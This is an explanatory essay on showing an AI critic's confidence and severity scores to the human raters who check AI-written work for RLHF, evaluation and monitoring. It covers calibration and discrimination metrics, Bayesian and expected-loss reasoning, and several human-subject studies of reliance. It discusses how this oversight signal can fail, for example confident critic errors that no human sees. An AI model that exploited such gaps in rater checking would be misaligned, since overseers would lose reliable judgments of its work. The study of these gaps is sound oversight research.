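# Showing confidence and severity scores on AI-flagged flaws to human evaluators

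## What confidence scores and severity labels tell a human evaluator

An AI critic is a model that looks for flaws in a piece of work, such as an essay, a program or an answer to a question, often written by another AI. It reports them as flags, each a claim that a particular part of the work has something wrong with it. A human rater reads the flags, decides which ones to believe, and then judges the work as a whole. Many systems give each flag a confidence score, which estimates how likely the flag is to be correct. Some give each flag a severity label, such as "minor" or "critical", which rates how much the flaw matters if it is real.

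Suppose a coding model has written a function that computes the average order value for each customer of a shop. The critic flags line 14, where the function divides by the customer's number of orders, because the function would crash for a customer with no orders. The flag is labeled "confidence 80%" and "severity: major". The rater has a few minutes for this item. The flag is a false alarm if an earlier part of the program already filters out customers without orders, which it may, but the rater would have to read another two hundred lines to find out.

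The rater's decision affects more than this one function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. If raters keep missing a kind of bug, training won't teach the model to avoid it, and if they believe false alarms, training pushes the model away from good code. Developers also want human judgments for evaluating models and monitoring them in use. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats training, evaluation and monitoring as uses of one oversight signal, and calls giving human raters an AI that can point out flaws "rater assistance". Unaided raters are likely to fall behind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, start from the premise that supervising a system gets harder as its capabilities outgrow the overseer's. Trębacz, Arnesen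 and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, warn that coding systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly review.

The 80% in the example could be the chance that line 14 really can divide by zero, or the chance that the function as a whole is wrong, which is what matters if the rater only has to mark it pass or fail. A hurried rater may even take it for a measure of how bad the problem is. These can easily differ. The crash may be real but confined to a test page that nobody visits, or the flag may be a false alarm while the function is wrong anyway because it counts refunded orders. It therefore helps to check exactly what the score refers to in any system or experiment. In much of the research, it refers to an AI's whole answer, such as a prediction that a hotel review is fake, so applying those results to single flags requires some care.

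### Calibration and discrimination

Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. For flags, perfect calibration means that

$$P(\text{flaw is real} \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

With a finite number of flags nobody can check this for every possible $p$, so researchers sort the scores into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compare averages within each bin. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

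$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of flags, $B_m$ is the set of flags in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are real, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average score. Suppose one bin has 50 flags with scores averaging 90%, another has 50 with scores averaging 60%, and 30 flags in each bin are real. The 60% bin is exactly right. The 90% bin is off by 0.30 and holds half the flags, so the ECE is 0.15.

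Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well the scores separate real flags from false ones, whatever their absolute level. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen real flag has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing (*Know When You're Wrong*, 2026).

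Scores can have either property without the other. The table shows four ways of scoring the same 100 flags, of which 30 are real and 70 are false. The ECE uses ten equal bins.

| Scores on the 100 flags | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on every flag | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% on every real flag, 85% on every false one | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| 90% on every flag | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 63% on 24 real and 14 false flags, 10% on the remaining 62 | about 0 | 0.8 |

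If 30% of a critic's flags are correct, giving every flag 30% confidence makes it perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a rater choose which flag to look at. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about answers in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, where a constant confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. The 95/85 critic has the opposite problem. Its scores would let a rater who knew how to read them sort the flags without a mistake, but a rater who took them at face value would believe all 70 false alarms.

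Both mismatches occur in real models. *Know When You're Wrong* reports high ECE together with strong discrimination in several open models, which push their probabilities too far towards the extremes. The opposite pattern appears in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared confidence stated in words, agreement among a model's answers, and a reading of its internal states. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to rank, but the agreement signal had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. This means its scores were much better at separating answers into groups with different success rates. The ratio is rough because the pooled comparison used somewhat different questions for each signal. Both studies scored whole answers, but the same arithmetic applies to flags.

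ECE has other weaknesses as a headline figure. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that it depends on the number of bins. With five bins instead of ten, the 85% and 95% scores in the table share a bin and the error drops from 0.61 to 0.58, even though the critic is the same. The paper also points out that uniformly high confidence can look well calibrated when accuracy is high. If 95 of 100 flags are real, a critic can assign 95% to every flag and get an ECE of zero, but the scores won't help the rater find the five false ones.

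Poor calibration is usually the easier defect to fix. Guo and colleagues describe histogram binning, which replaces each score with the share of predictions in the same score range that were correct on a separate set of cases. This would turn the 95/85 critic's scores into 100% and 0%. It would turn the uniform 90% into a uniform 30%, which is calibrated but just as useless. The method also requires flags that someone has already checked, from the same kind of work the critic will review.

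### How an ideal rater would use a score

Take a rater who believes, before seeing any score, that a flag like the one on line 14 has a 0.3 chance of being real. This starting belief, the prior, might come from the critic's track record and a quick look at the code. Now a "high confidence" label appears. What the rater needs to know is how often the label appears on real flags and how often on false ones. Say it appears on 80% of real flags and 20% of false ones. Bayes' theorem then gives

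$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{high}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63.$$

The label has roughly doubled the rater's belief. Its absence is informative too, since an unlabelled flag drops to about 0.10. (These are the 63% and 10% in the last row of the table.)

Suppose instead that the label appears on 95% of real flags and 95% of false ones. The rater's probability that a flag is real stays at 0.3, because a label changes that probability only through the ratio of the two rates, which here is one. When the critic is highly confident about nearly everything, the ratio is close to one, so a high score gives the rater almost no information.

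Stated confidence does tend to bunch up in this way. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three small open models on a set of mathematics problems. For all three models, most of the confidence scores fell on a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. The scores still vary a little, so the difference between 90% and 95% might mean something, but a rater would have to know to look for it.

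The prior matters as much as the label, and people are bad at using it. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, recount the classic example of breast cancer screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of the women screened have cancer, so a woman who tests positive has only about a 7% chance of having it. Many people, including physicians, answer 80% instead. Raters can make the same mistake with flags. If the coding model improves until only 5% of the critic's flags are real, the 80/20 label raises the probability that a flag is real to about 0.17, compared with 0.63 before. A score calibrated on last year's buggier code is then too high, even though the critic is no worse at telling real flaws from false ones.

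The calculation also requires that the label add something to what the rater has already noticed. If the critic is confident because the division on line 14 looks suspicious, and the rater set the prior at 0.3 for the same reason, then multiplying the two uses the same evidence twice.

### Severity and the decision to check

Which flag deserves attention first depends on both how likely it is to be a real flaw and how severe that flaw would be. Ignoring a flag with a 30% chance of being a 10-point flaw has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, while ignoring one with a 90% chance of being a 1-point flaw has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 points. A rater who works down a list sorted by confidence would open the less important flag first.

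Checking has a cost as well, mostly in time. If $p$ is the probability that the flaw is real, $L$ the loss from letting it through and $c$ the cost of a check, all in the same units, then checking beats ignoring the flag when

$$p \times L > c.$$

If checking a flag takes effort worth 2 points, the rater should check the 30% flag and skip the 90% one. Trębacz and colleagues use a longer version of this calculation, which also subtracts the damage from false alarms, to decide which comments an AI code reviewer should make. They say that a typo in a code comment in a personal research notebook may not be worth pointing out. Such a typo is a nitpick, meaning a true flag with an $L$ near zero, and it isn't worth checking at any confidence level.

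The rule can also be used to calculate how much a confidence score is worth. Of the 100 flags in the earlier example, 30 are real. Suppose the rater loses 10 points for each real flaw missed and 2 for each check. Without informative scores, skipping a flag loses 3 points on average and checking it loses 2, so the rater should check all 100 and lose 200 points. With the 80/20 label, the rater checks the 38 flags marked "high", losing 76 points, and skips the other 62. Six of those are real flaws, which lose another 60 points, for a total of 136. The label therefore saves 64 points, all from the flags it lets the rater skip. A label that is the same on every flag saves nothing. Even a good label doesn't help if missing a flaw loses only 1 point, because then the rater shouldn't check any flags, whatever their labels.

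This simplified picture assumes that a check always settles whether a flag is correct, which it may not for a subtle bug, and it compares checking only with ignoring the flag. A rater can also accept a flag without checking it, at the risk of marking down good work with probability $1-p$. When $p$ is high enough, that risk may be too small to justify a check. Checking is therefore most useful for middle values of $p$, where neither accepting nor ignoring the flag is safe.

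Severity labels can go wrong in the same way as confidence scores. If the critic labels flaws as more serious than careful assessment supports (severity inflation), the rater overestimates $L$ and thinks more checks are worthwhile than really are. If the critic marks everything "critical", the label no longer helps the rater rank the flags.

### Measuring reliance

Real raters do not carry out these calculations, so researchers observe their behaviour. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Some papers call these misuse and disuse. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. A rater may distrust a critic and still accept its flags to save time.

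The simplest measurement splits the cases by whether the AI was right. Among the correct flags, the experimenter counts how many the rater rejected, and among the false alarms, how many the rater accepted. The trouble is that a rater who accepts a correct flag may have spotted the flaw already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having participants decide alone, then see the advice, then decide again. They keep only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, and compute two ratios:

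$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{person wrong, AI right, person switches}}{\text{all cases with person wrong, AI right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{person right, AI wrong, person holds firm}}{\text{all cases with person right, AI wrong}}$$

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on exactly half of them. Among participants who saw the advice without explanations, relative AI reliance (how often they switched to right advice) was 29.59%, and relative self-reliance (how often they kept their own answer when the advice was wrong) was 71.87%. An ideal participant would score 100% on both. These participants switched to wrong advice 28.13% of the time, almost as often as to right advice, so they seem to have stuck to their first answers with little regard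 for whether the AI was right. This makes it hard to agree with Schemmer and colleagues, who read the 71.87% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI switched to right advice 38.87% of the time and to wrong advice 30.55% of the time, which looks more like telling the two apart, though only weakly.

A single figure for "appropriate reliance" can mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations than without (37.7% against 40.0%, a difference well within chance variation), and the effect of explanations on following the advice did not measurably depend on whether the advice was right. The paper warns against treating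 the gain as evidence that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong. A confidence score could produce the same result. If a critic is usually right, anything that makes raters agree with it more will improve their accuracy, even a meaningless "95%" on every flag.

Over-reliance rates also depend on which cases the denominator includes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, the teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out correct. The 1.7% is not directly comparable with Schemmer and colleagues' 28.13%, because it also counts occasions when the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. This over-reliance rate rose above 10% when two AIs agreed on the same wrong answer.

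A deeper objection to judging reliance case by case is that it faults raters even when they use the label as well as anyone could. Suppose a rater must accept or reject each of the 100 flags without being able to check any of them. With the 80/20 label, and if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to accept the 38 flags marked "high" and reject the rest. The case-by-case count would still record 14 instances of over-reliance and 6 of under-reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a different benchmark, an ideal Bayesian decision-maker who has the same information as the participant. Over-reliance then means following the AI more often than this ideal decision-maker would, among cases where the participant and the AI disagree. The framework divides the participant's loss relative to the ideal into a reliance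 loss, from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and a discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases.

The split can change the diagnosis, as it did when Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. The original team had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling raters a critic's overall hit rate might correct how often they follow it, but only scores that separate its correct flags from its wrong ones can help them judge when to follow it. When every case is a unique piece of text, however, Guo and colleagues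 can only put bounds on how well an ideal decision-maker would do.

It is uncertain how well any of this describes people reading flags on AI-written work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. In 20 of them the participants were novices, and the tasks mostly had a fixed right answer and advice that people could only accept or reject. A flag can be partly right, since the critic may point at the right line but give the wrong reason, or find a real flaw but exaggerate its severity. Neither ratio accounts for a rater who accepts only part of such a flag. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar problem with measuring reliance on AI text in general, since people can adopt one part of it and reject another. The ratios also count a dismissed flaw worth 10 points the same as one worth 1. They leave out flaws the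 critic missed, though Trębacz and colleagues worry that programming teams will come to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

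## Confidence percentages beside an AI's prediction

The most direct way to test a confidence score is to show it to some people, hide it from others and compare their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) did this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They showed 72 people profiles from the 1994 US census and asked whether each person profiled earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how many people in ten with each attribute earned more than that. The confidence score applied to the AI's whole prediction ("above" or "below"), not to a flaw in somebody's work.

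After 20 practice profiles with the right answers, each participant judged 40 more. They made their own guess, saw some information from the AI, and then kept their guess or took the AI's. A right final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents. The experiment varied three things independently, which made eight groups of nine people. Half the participants saw a confidence score, phrased as "correct N times out of 10" on similar individuals. Half saw the AI's prediction, while the rest had to decide whether to accept it without seeing it. Half worked with a version of the AI that they knew had no data on marital status.

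Zhang and colleagues checked that the AI's scores were well calibrated. They drew equal numbers of profiles from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so hard cases were more common than in a random sample. On these profiles, the AI was right 75% of the time, and participants working on their own were right 65% of the time.

Without a confidence score, people switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every confidence level. When they saw the score, they switched much more often if it was above 80%, even if they couldn't see the prediction itself. That is how people should use a calibrated score, but seeing it didn't make their final answers more accurate.

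### Why accuracy did not improve

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the AI found the same profiles hard. A short calculation shows why this matters. In a yes-or-no task, when the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Take all the cases at one confidence level, and let $a$ be the AI's accuracy on them and $h$ the person's. Cases that both get right count equally towards $a$ and $h$, so

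$$P(\text{only AI right}) - P(\text{only person right}) = a - h.$$

Whoever is more accurate at that confidence level is therefore right in most of the disagreements. In this experiment the AI was more accurate at every level, although its lead shrank when its confidence was low. A participant with nothing else to go on should have taken the AI's answer every time, just as they should have without a score. A confidence of 55% correctly meant that the AI might be wrong, but the participant's own guess was more likely to be wrong. Following the AI more often was the right response to the highest scores, but participants seldom disagreed with it at those scores anyway.

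*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result with 94 people on the same task. Showing a calibrated confidence score did not significantly change accuracy. It reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, perhaps because it made people warier of the AI in general.

If this explanation is right, a score should help people who know something the AI doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tried to test this with the AI that lacked marital status, and found no clear benefit. But the test was weak because leaving out marital status lowered the AI's accuracy on ordinary cases only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it could do very little to help participants correct the AI.

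In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play a card game. In each round, the computer picked a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The participant saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the picked card's colour, and could change the guess after seeing the AI's confidence that the card was red. The AI was perfectly calibrated, but it had only about as much information as someone who had seen 13 cards, so participants always had information to add.

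Simply knowing something extra turned out not to be enough. In one group, the experimenters biased the 21 visible cards towards black whenever the pile was redder than the AI's score implied, and towards red whenever it was less red. Among piles with the same AI score, more visible red cards therefore tended to mean a less red pile. In two other groups, participants could combine the visible cards and the score in the natural way. Among participants who started with the wrong colour, those in these two groups ended on the right one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the first group. Recalibrating the AI's scores to account for participants' own confidence improved the first group's results by only about 2 points. So private knowledge helps if it is still informative once the person has seen the score.

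Theoretical work supports this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a model in which a person with AI help beats both the person alone and the AI alone only while the AI is strong enough to help but not to replace the person. That range narrows as the person's and the AI's information overlaps more. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how human and AI errors must correlate for the two to complement each other, and finds that current models don't naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks.

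In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), however, Gagan Bansal and others tested 1,626 people on three tasks, and the human-AI teams outperformed both people alone and AI alone in every condition. Even the simplest display included the AI's confidence, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the score.

### Better and worse classifiers

How much more accurate the AI is than people may also matter. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) varied this by giving each of 135 people one of three image classifiers. One was clearly less accurate than people, one was about as accurate and one was more accurate. Participants sorted 192 images, distorted with visual noise, into 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. For each image, they chose a category, saw the classifier's advice and chose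 again. Some participants saw only the classifier's top category, marked in a fixed shade of green. Others saw all 16 categories in green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

The shades raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, had no significant effect with the middle one, and cut the odds by 23% with the worst. These effects are modest. Someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 82% of the time with the best classifier and about 75% with the worst.

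The shades also made people change their answers less often with the best classifier (the odds fell by 30%) and more often with the worst (the odds rose by 56%). Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that pale shades from the best classifier gave confident participants a reason to keep their own answers.

The worst classifier also had the worst-calibrated scores, as Tejeda Lemus and colleagues point out, so the harm may have come from misleading shades rather than low accuracy. The results therefore don't establish that only a good AI should show its confidence. They also may not apply to a percentage on a flag, because the shaded display revealed the classifier's second and third choices, which the plain display hid and a percentage wouldn't show.

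### Fact-checking with a search engine

Fact-checking is closer to a rater's job than judging a noisy image, because fact-checkers can look things up rather than rely only on what is on the screen. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with web searches allowed. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers converted its output into a calibrated probability that the statement was true. This number gave both the prediction and the confidence, so 90% meant "true, fairly sure" and 10% meant "false, fairly sure".

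In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability on every statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment helped, but when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI.

A second stage compared five arrangements.

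| Who decides | What the person sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person | No AI probability | 68.9% |
| Person | The exact probability | 72.3% |
| Person | One of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, person otherwise | No individual probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, person otherwise | The exact probability | 74.9% |

The AI's probability improved people's judgments by about 3.5 points. Some of that gain must come from the prediction itself, because the people in the first row saw neither the prediction nor its probability. In the last two rows, where the score had already determined which statements went to a person, showing it to that person added 0.2 points, which is well within chance. In this task the score was much more useful for dividing up the work than for advising the people who did it. The three rounded values also did as well as the exact percentages,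 so the extra precision was of little use.

Agarwal and colleagues found that people didn't follow the AI's confident predictions more closely mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. They estimated how informative that evidence was from the judgments people made without AI help, then compared how strongly people responded to it and to the AI's number with how an ideal Bayesian would respond. People gave the AI's number close to its proper weight but gave their own evidence far too much. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. In the fitted model, removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing the slight underweighting of the AI's number would raise it by only 0.1.

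This may be true only of amateurs. An earlier study, also led by Agarwal, found that radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in their own readings. A remedy that works for crowdworkers could therefore fail with expert raters.

People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. This is sensible up to a point, because checking is less useful when the answer is nearly settled, but it means that people scrutinize the AI's mistakes less when it is confident. The estimated damage to people's own judgment was small and concentrated in statements that the AI rated as probably false.

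### Correcting the person's own confidence

If overconfidence is the problem, it might help to correct it before people see any advice. Ma and colleagues tried this on the income task with 117 people, all of whom saw the AI's score. One group first had a feedback session that showed them the right answers and whether their stated confidence had been too high or too low. Afterwards, their confidence matched their accuracy better than the other group's did. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with the answer, theirs or the AI's, that had the higher confidence. Under-reliance fell, over-reliance did not change significantly, and final accuracy was higher.

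Better reliance probably explains little of the gain in accuracy. The feedback session also gave participants practice, which raised their accuracy before seeing any advice to 78%, above the AI's 75%. Their accuracy after seeing the advice was not significantly higher than before. On cases where participants initially disagreed with the AI, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly either.

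However, the trained group made more mistakes than the untrained one when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, because siding with the more confident party is the wrong policy in those cases. Such cases occur even when the AI is perfectly calibrated.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers shifted towards the AI's displayed confidence, and that this shift persisted when they later worked alone. Feedback during the task reduced this shift. A rater who feels 90% sure after reading a flag marked 90% may only be repeating the AI's number, so that feeling is a poor reason to skip a check.

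### Rescaling the displayed number

Another option is to leave people as they are and change what they see. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, started from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. On this account people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the perceived probability is

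$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, the value Nizri and colleagues used for Americans, a displayed 90% feels like about 79% and a displayed 10% like about 17%. They applied an approximate inverse of this formula to calibrated predictions so that people would perceive something close to the true probability.

In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers. Calibration alone made little difference to how closely people's actions tracked the predictions, even though it cut the rain model's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008. In both tasks, people's actions correlated more strongly with predictions that were calibrated and rescaled than with predictions that were only calibrated. People's stated trust in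 the model did not differ significantly between these two conditions.

This shows that people followed the rescaled numbers more closely, but Nizri and colleagues did not measure whether people's decisions improved. Following the numbers more closely would probably have helped the fact-checkers, who gave confident predictions too little weight, but it could do harm where people have good reason to be cautious about a prediction. The method also deliberately shows percentages that don't match how often the predictions are correct. Agarwal and colleagues considered exaggerating scores for a similar purpose, and warn that the benefit may wear off once people learn that the scores aren't calibrated.

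### From predictions to flags

None of these experiments scored individual flags. A percentage may matter less beside a flag than it did beside an income prediction, for two reasons. First, a flag usually comes with an explanation, which may draw attention away from the number. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that confidence did not strongly predict when people switched to the AI's answer, and that its influence depended heavily on the quality of the explanation. Second, raters learn from experience how reliable the critic is. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the AI's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did.

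However, a flag gives the rater a specific place to look. Zhang's participants could respond to a low score only by falling back on a weaker guess, whereas a rater can investigate. Suppose the critic saw only the function containing line 14 and gives its divide-by-zero warning a confidence of 55%. A rater who reads the rest of the program may find a filter the critic never saw, which makes the flag a false alarm. The score has then helped by directing the rater to a flag worth checking. A rater who just rereads line 14 is in much the same position as Zhang's participants, and even a perfectly calibrated 55% will hardly help.

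A reasonably accurate score can thus help a rater decide where to spend time, but it can't provide the knowledge needed to settle a doubtful flag. It also won't reliably stop a rater who misreads the code from overruling a correct 95% flag. The fact-checking results suggest accepting the critic's most confident verdicts automatically and giving people only the uncertain ones. No human would then see the confident mistakes, which would be one in twenty of the flags scored at 95% if the scores are calibrated.

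## Confidence scores that are too high or too low

Most of the experiments so far gave people scores that roughly matched how often the AI was right. A critic's scores can be consistently too high or too low, and this matters when it changes what the rater does. In the earlier example of 100 flags, any flag above 20% was worth checking. Correct scores of 63% on 38 flags and 10% on the other 62 limited the rater's loss to 136 points.

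Suppose an overconfident critic displays 90% and 55% instead. A rater who believes these scores checks everything and loses 200 points, the same as with no scores. An underconfident critic that displays 15% and 2% is worse, because the rater checks nothing, misses all 30 real flaws and loses 300 points. If the penalty for each check were 5 points, overconfidence would be worse. The rater would lose 500 points with the overconfident critic, 300 with the underconfident one and 250 with correct scores.

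All three critics rank the flags in the same order, so a rater who knew how far the scores were off could correct them without losing information. The effect of the error therefore depends largely on whether raters notice it and how they respond.

### Scores that are ten points off

Researchers at the National University of Singapore tested the effects of confidence scores that were too high or too low, using photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. In the first of two online experiments, 126 people named the city in each of 30 photos, saw a simulated AI's answer with a confidence percentage for the whole answer, and could then change their own answer. They were split into three groups of 42. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its displayed confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Individual scores were within 15 points of the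 average. People working alone were right 65.1% of the time. Participants never learned which answers were right, even for the ten practice photos.

A second experiment, with 126 new people, used the same three AIs but warned participants about the scores beforehand.

| | Average score 60% | Average score 70% | Average score 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | | | |
| Adoption of AI's answer | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
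| Over-reliance | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Under-reliance | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| **With warning** | | | |
| Adoption of AI's answer | 44.9% | 58.8% | 46.1% |
| Over-reliance | 32.1% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Under-reliance | 80.3% | 72.7% | 80.4% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

The percentages fit together if over-reliance is a share of the nine photos that the AI got wrong, and under-reliance is a share of the 21 that it got right, including those where the participant already had the right answer. On that reading, the 73% under-reliance figure doesn't mean that people turned down three quarters of the AI's good advice.

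Without a warning, people with the overconfident AI switched to a right answer on about 5.6 photos, against 5.7 for people with the calibrated one. They switched to a wrong answer on about 3.7 photos, against 2.5. The higher scores therefore led to more wrong switches but no more right ones. If people's unaided mistakes were spread evenly across the photos, they would have started out wrong on only about seven of the 21, so the calibrated group was already following most of the advice that would have corrected a mistake.

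Confidence scores that are too low make people less likely to take good advice without protecting them from bad advice. Participants with the underconfident AI switched to a right answer on only about 3.5 photos, yet they accepted wrong answers about as often as the calibrated group. Overconfidence and underconfidence each lowered accuracy by roughly five points.

Only about 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and the three groups reported similar trust in their AIs. This isn't surprising, since participants could judge the AI only by whether it agreed with them, as is often true of raters reading flags.

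The 70% scores were calibrated only on average, so the experiment tested their overall level, not whether they distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Warning people about the scores

In the second experiment, a message told each participant whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and explained the term with an example. Participants then practised on ten photos. This time they saw the right answer after each photo and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About 74% of those with the overconfident AI now recognised that it was overconfident.

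Their results hardly improved. Over-reliance fell from 41.3% to 31.6%, but under-reliance rose from 73.2% to 80.4%, and the gain in accuracy was 8.0 points against 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups with badly calibrated scores still gained significantly less accuracy than the group with calibrated scores.

People seem to have responded to the warning by trusting the AI less overall, when the sensible response was to take about ten points off every score. On a seven-point scale, trust in the overconfident AI's answers was 5.2 without the warning and 4.4 with it, although the answers were equally accurate either way. The results for the underconfident AI are stronger evidence of this, because its warning meant that the AI was right more often than its scores implied. Trust in its answers was still lower with the warning, at 4.4 against 5.0, and people did not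 adopt them significantly more often.

The wording may have made things worse. The message about overconfidence gave the example of an AI with 90% confidence scores that is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap averaged 10 points. A participant who took the example literally would have overcorrected.

The Singapore researchers still favour telling users when an AI is poorly calibrated, as long as designers also find ways to restore trust in its answers. But a developer who knows how far off a critic's scores are can correct them before raters see them, so a warning makes sense mainly when the developer doesn't know the size of the error.

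### Labels that point the wrong way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, reports a much larger effect. In the study, 184 people worked on 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with "calibrated" advice and by 2 points on puzzles with "miscalibrated" advice.

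Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" in an unusual sense. They called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, as it was for eight puzzles. They called it miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, as it was for seven. The other five puzzles had medium confidence labels.

Calibration is a property of a set of scores, not of a single answer. If "high" means 80%, a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong on one in five of its high-confidence answers, and this scheme would count each of those as miscalibrated. The labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly on the eight "calibrated" puzzles and were exactly reversed on the seven "miscalibrated" ones. The comparison is therefore closer to a test of discrimination, in its most extreme form, than of calibration.

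No participant worked with a well-calibrated AI. Every participant saw all 20 puzzles, so they all worked with the same AI. Its high and low confidence labels were right eight times out of 15, little better than chance. The 20-point and 2-point gains come from sorting that AI's answers afterwards by whether the label was right.

The reliance figures contain the same overlap. Fregosi and colleagues measured over-reliance among people who had started with the right answer, as the ratio of how often they gave in to wrong advice to how often they held firm. This ratio was 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence advice, and 0.14 for both calibrated and low-confidence advice. The figures match because they describe the same puzzles, since the study defines wrong advice with a high-confidence label as miscalibrated.

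The remaining evidence still shows that people take the labels at face value. The corresponding measure of under-reliance is how often people who started out wrong rejected right advice, divided by how often they accepted it. It was 0.53 when the label was high and 5.96 when it was low, so people mostly accepted good advice with a high label and mostly rejected good advice with a low one. Each puzzle always came with the same advice and the same label, in a fixed order, so some of this difference could come from the puzzles themselves.

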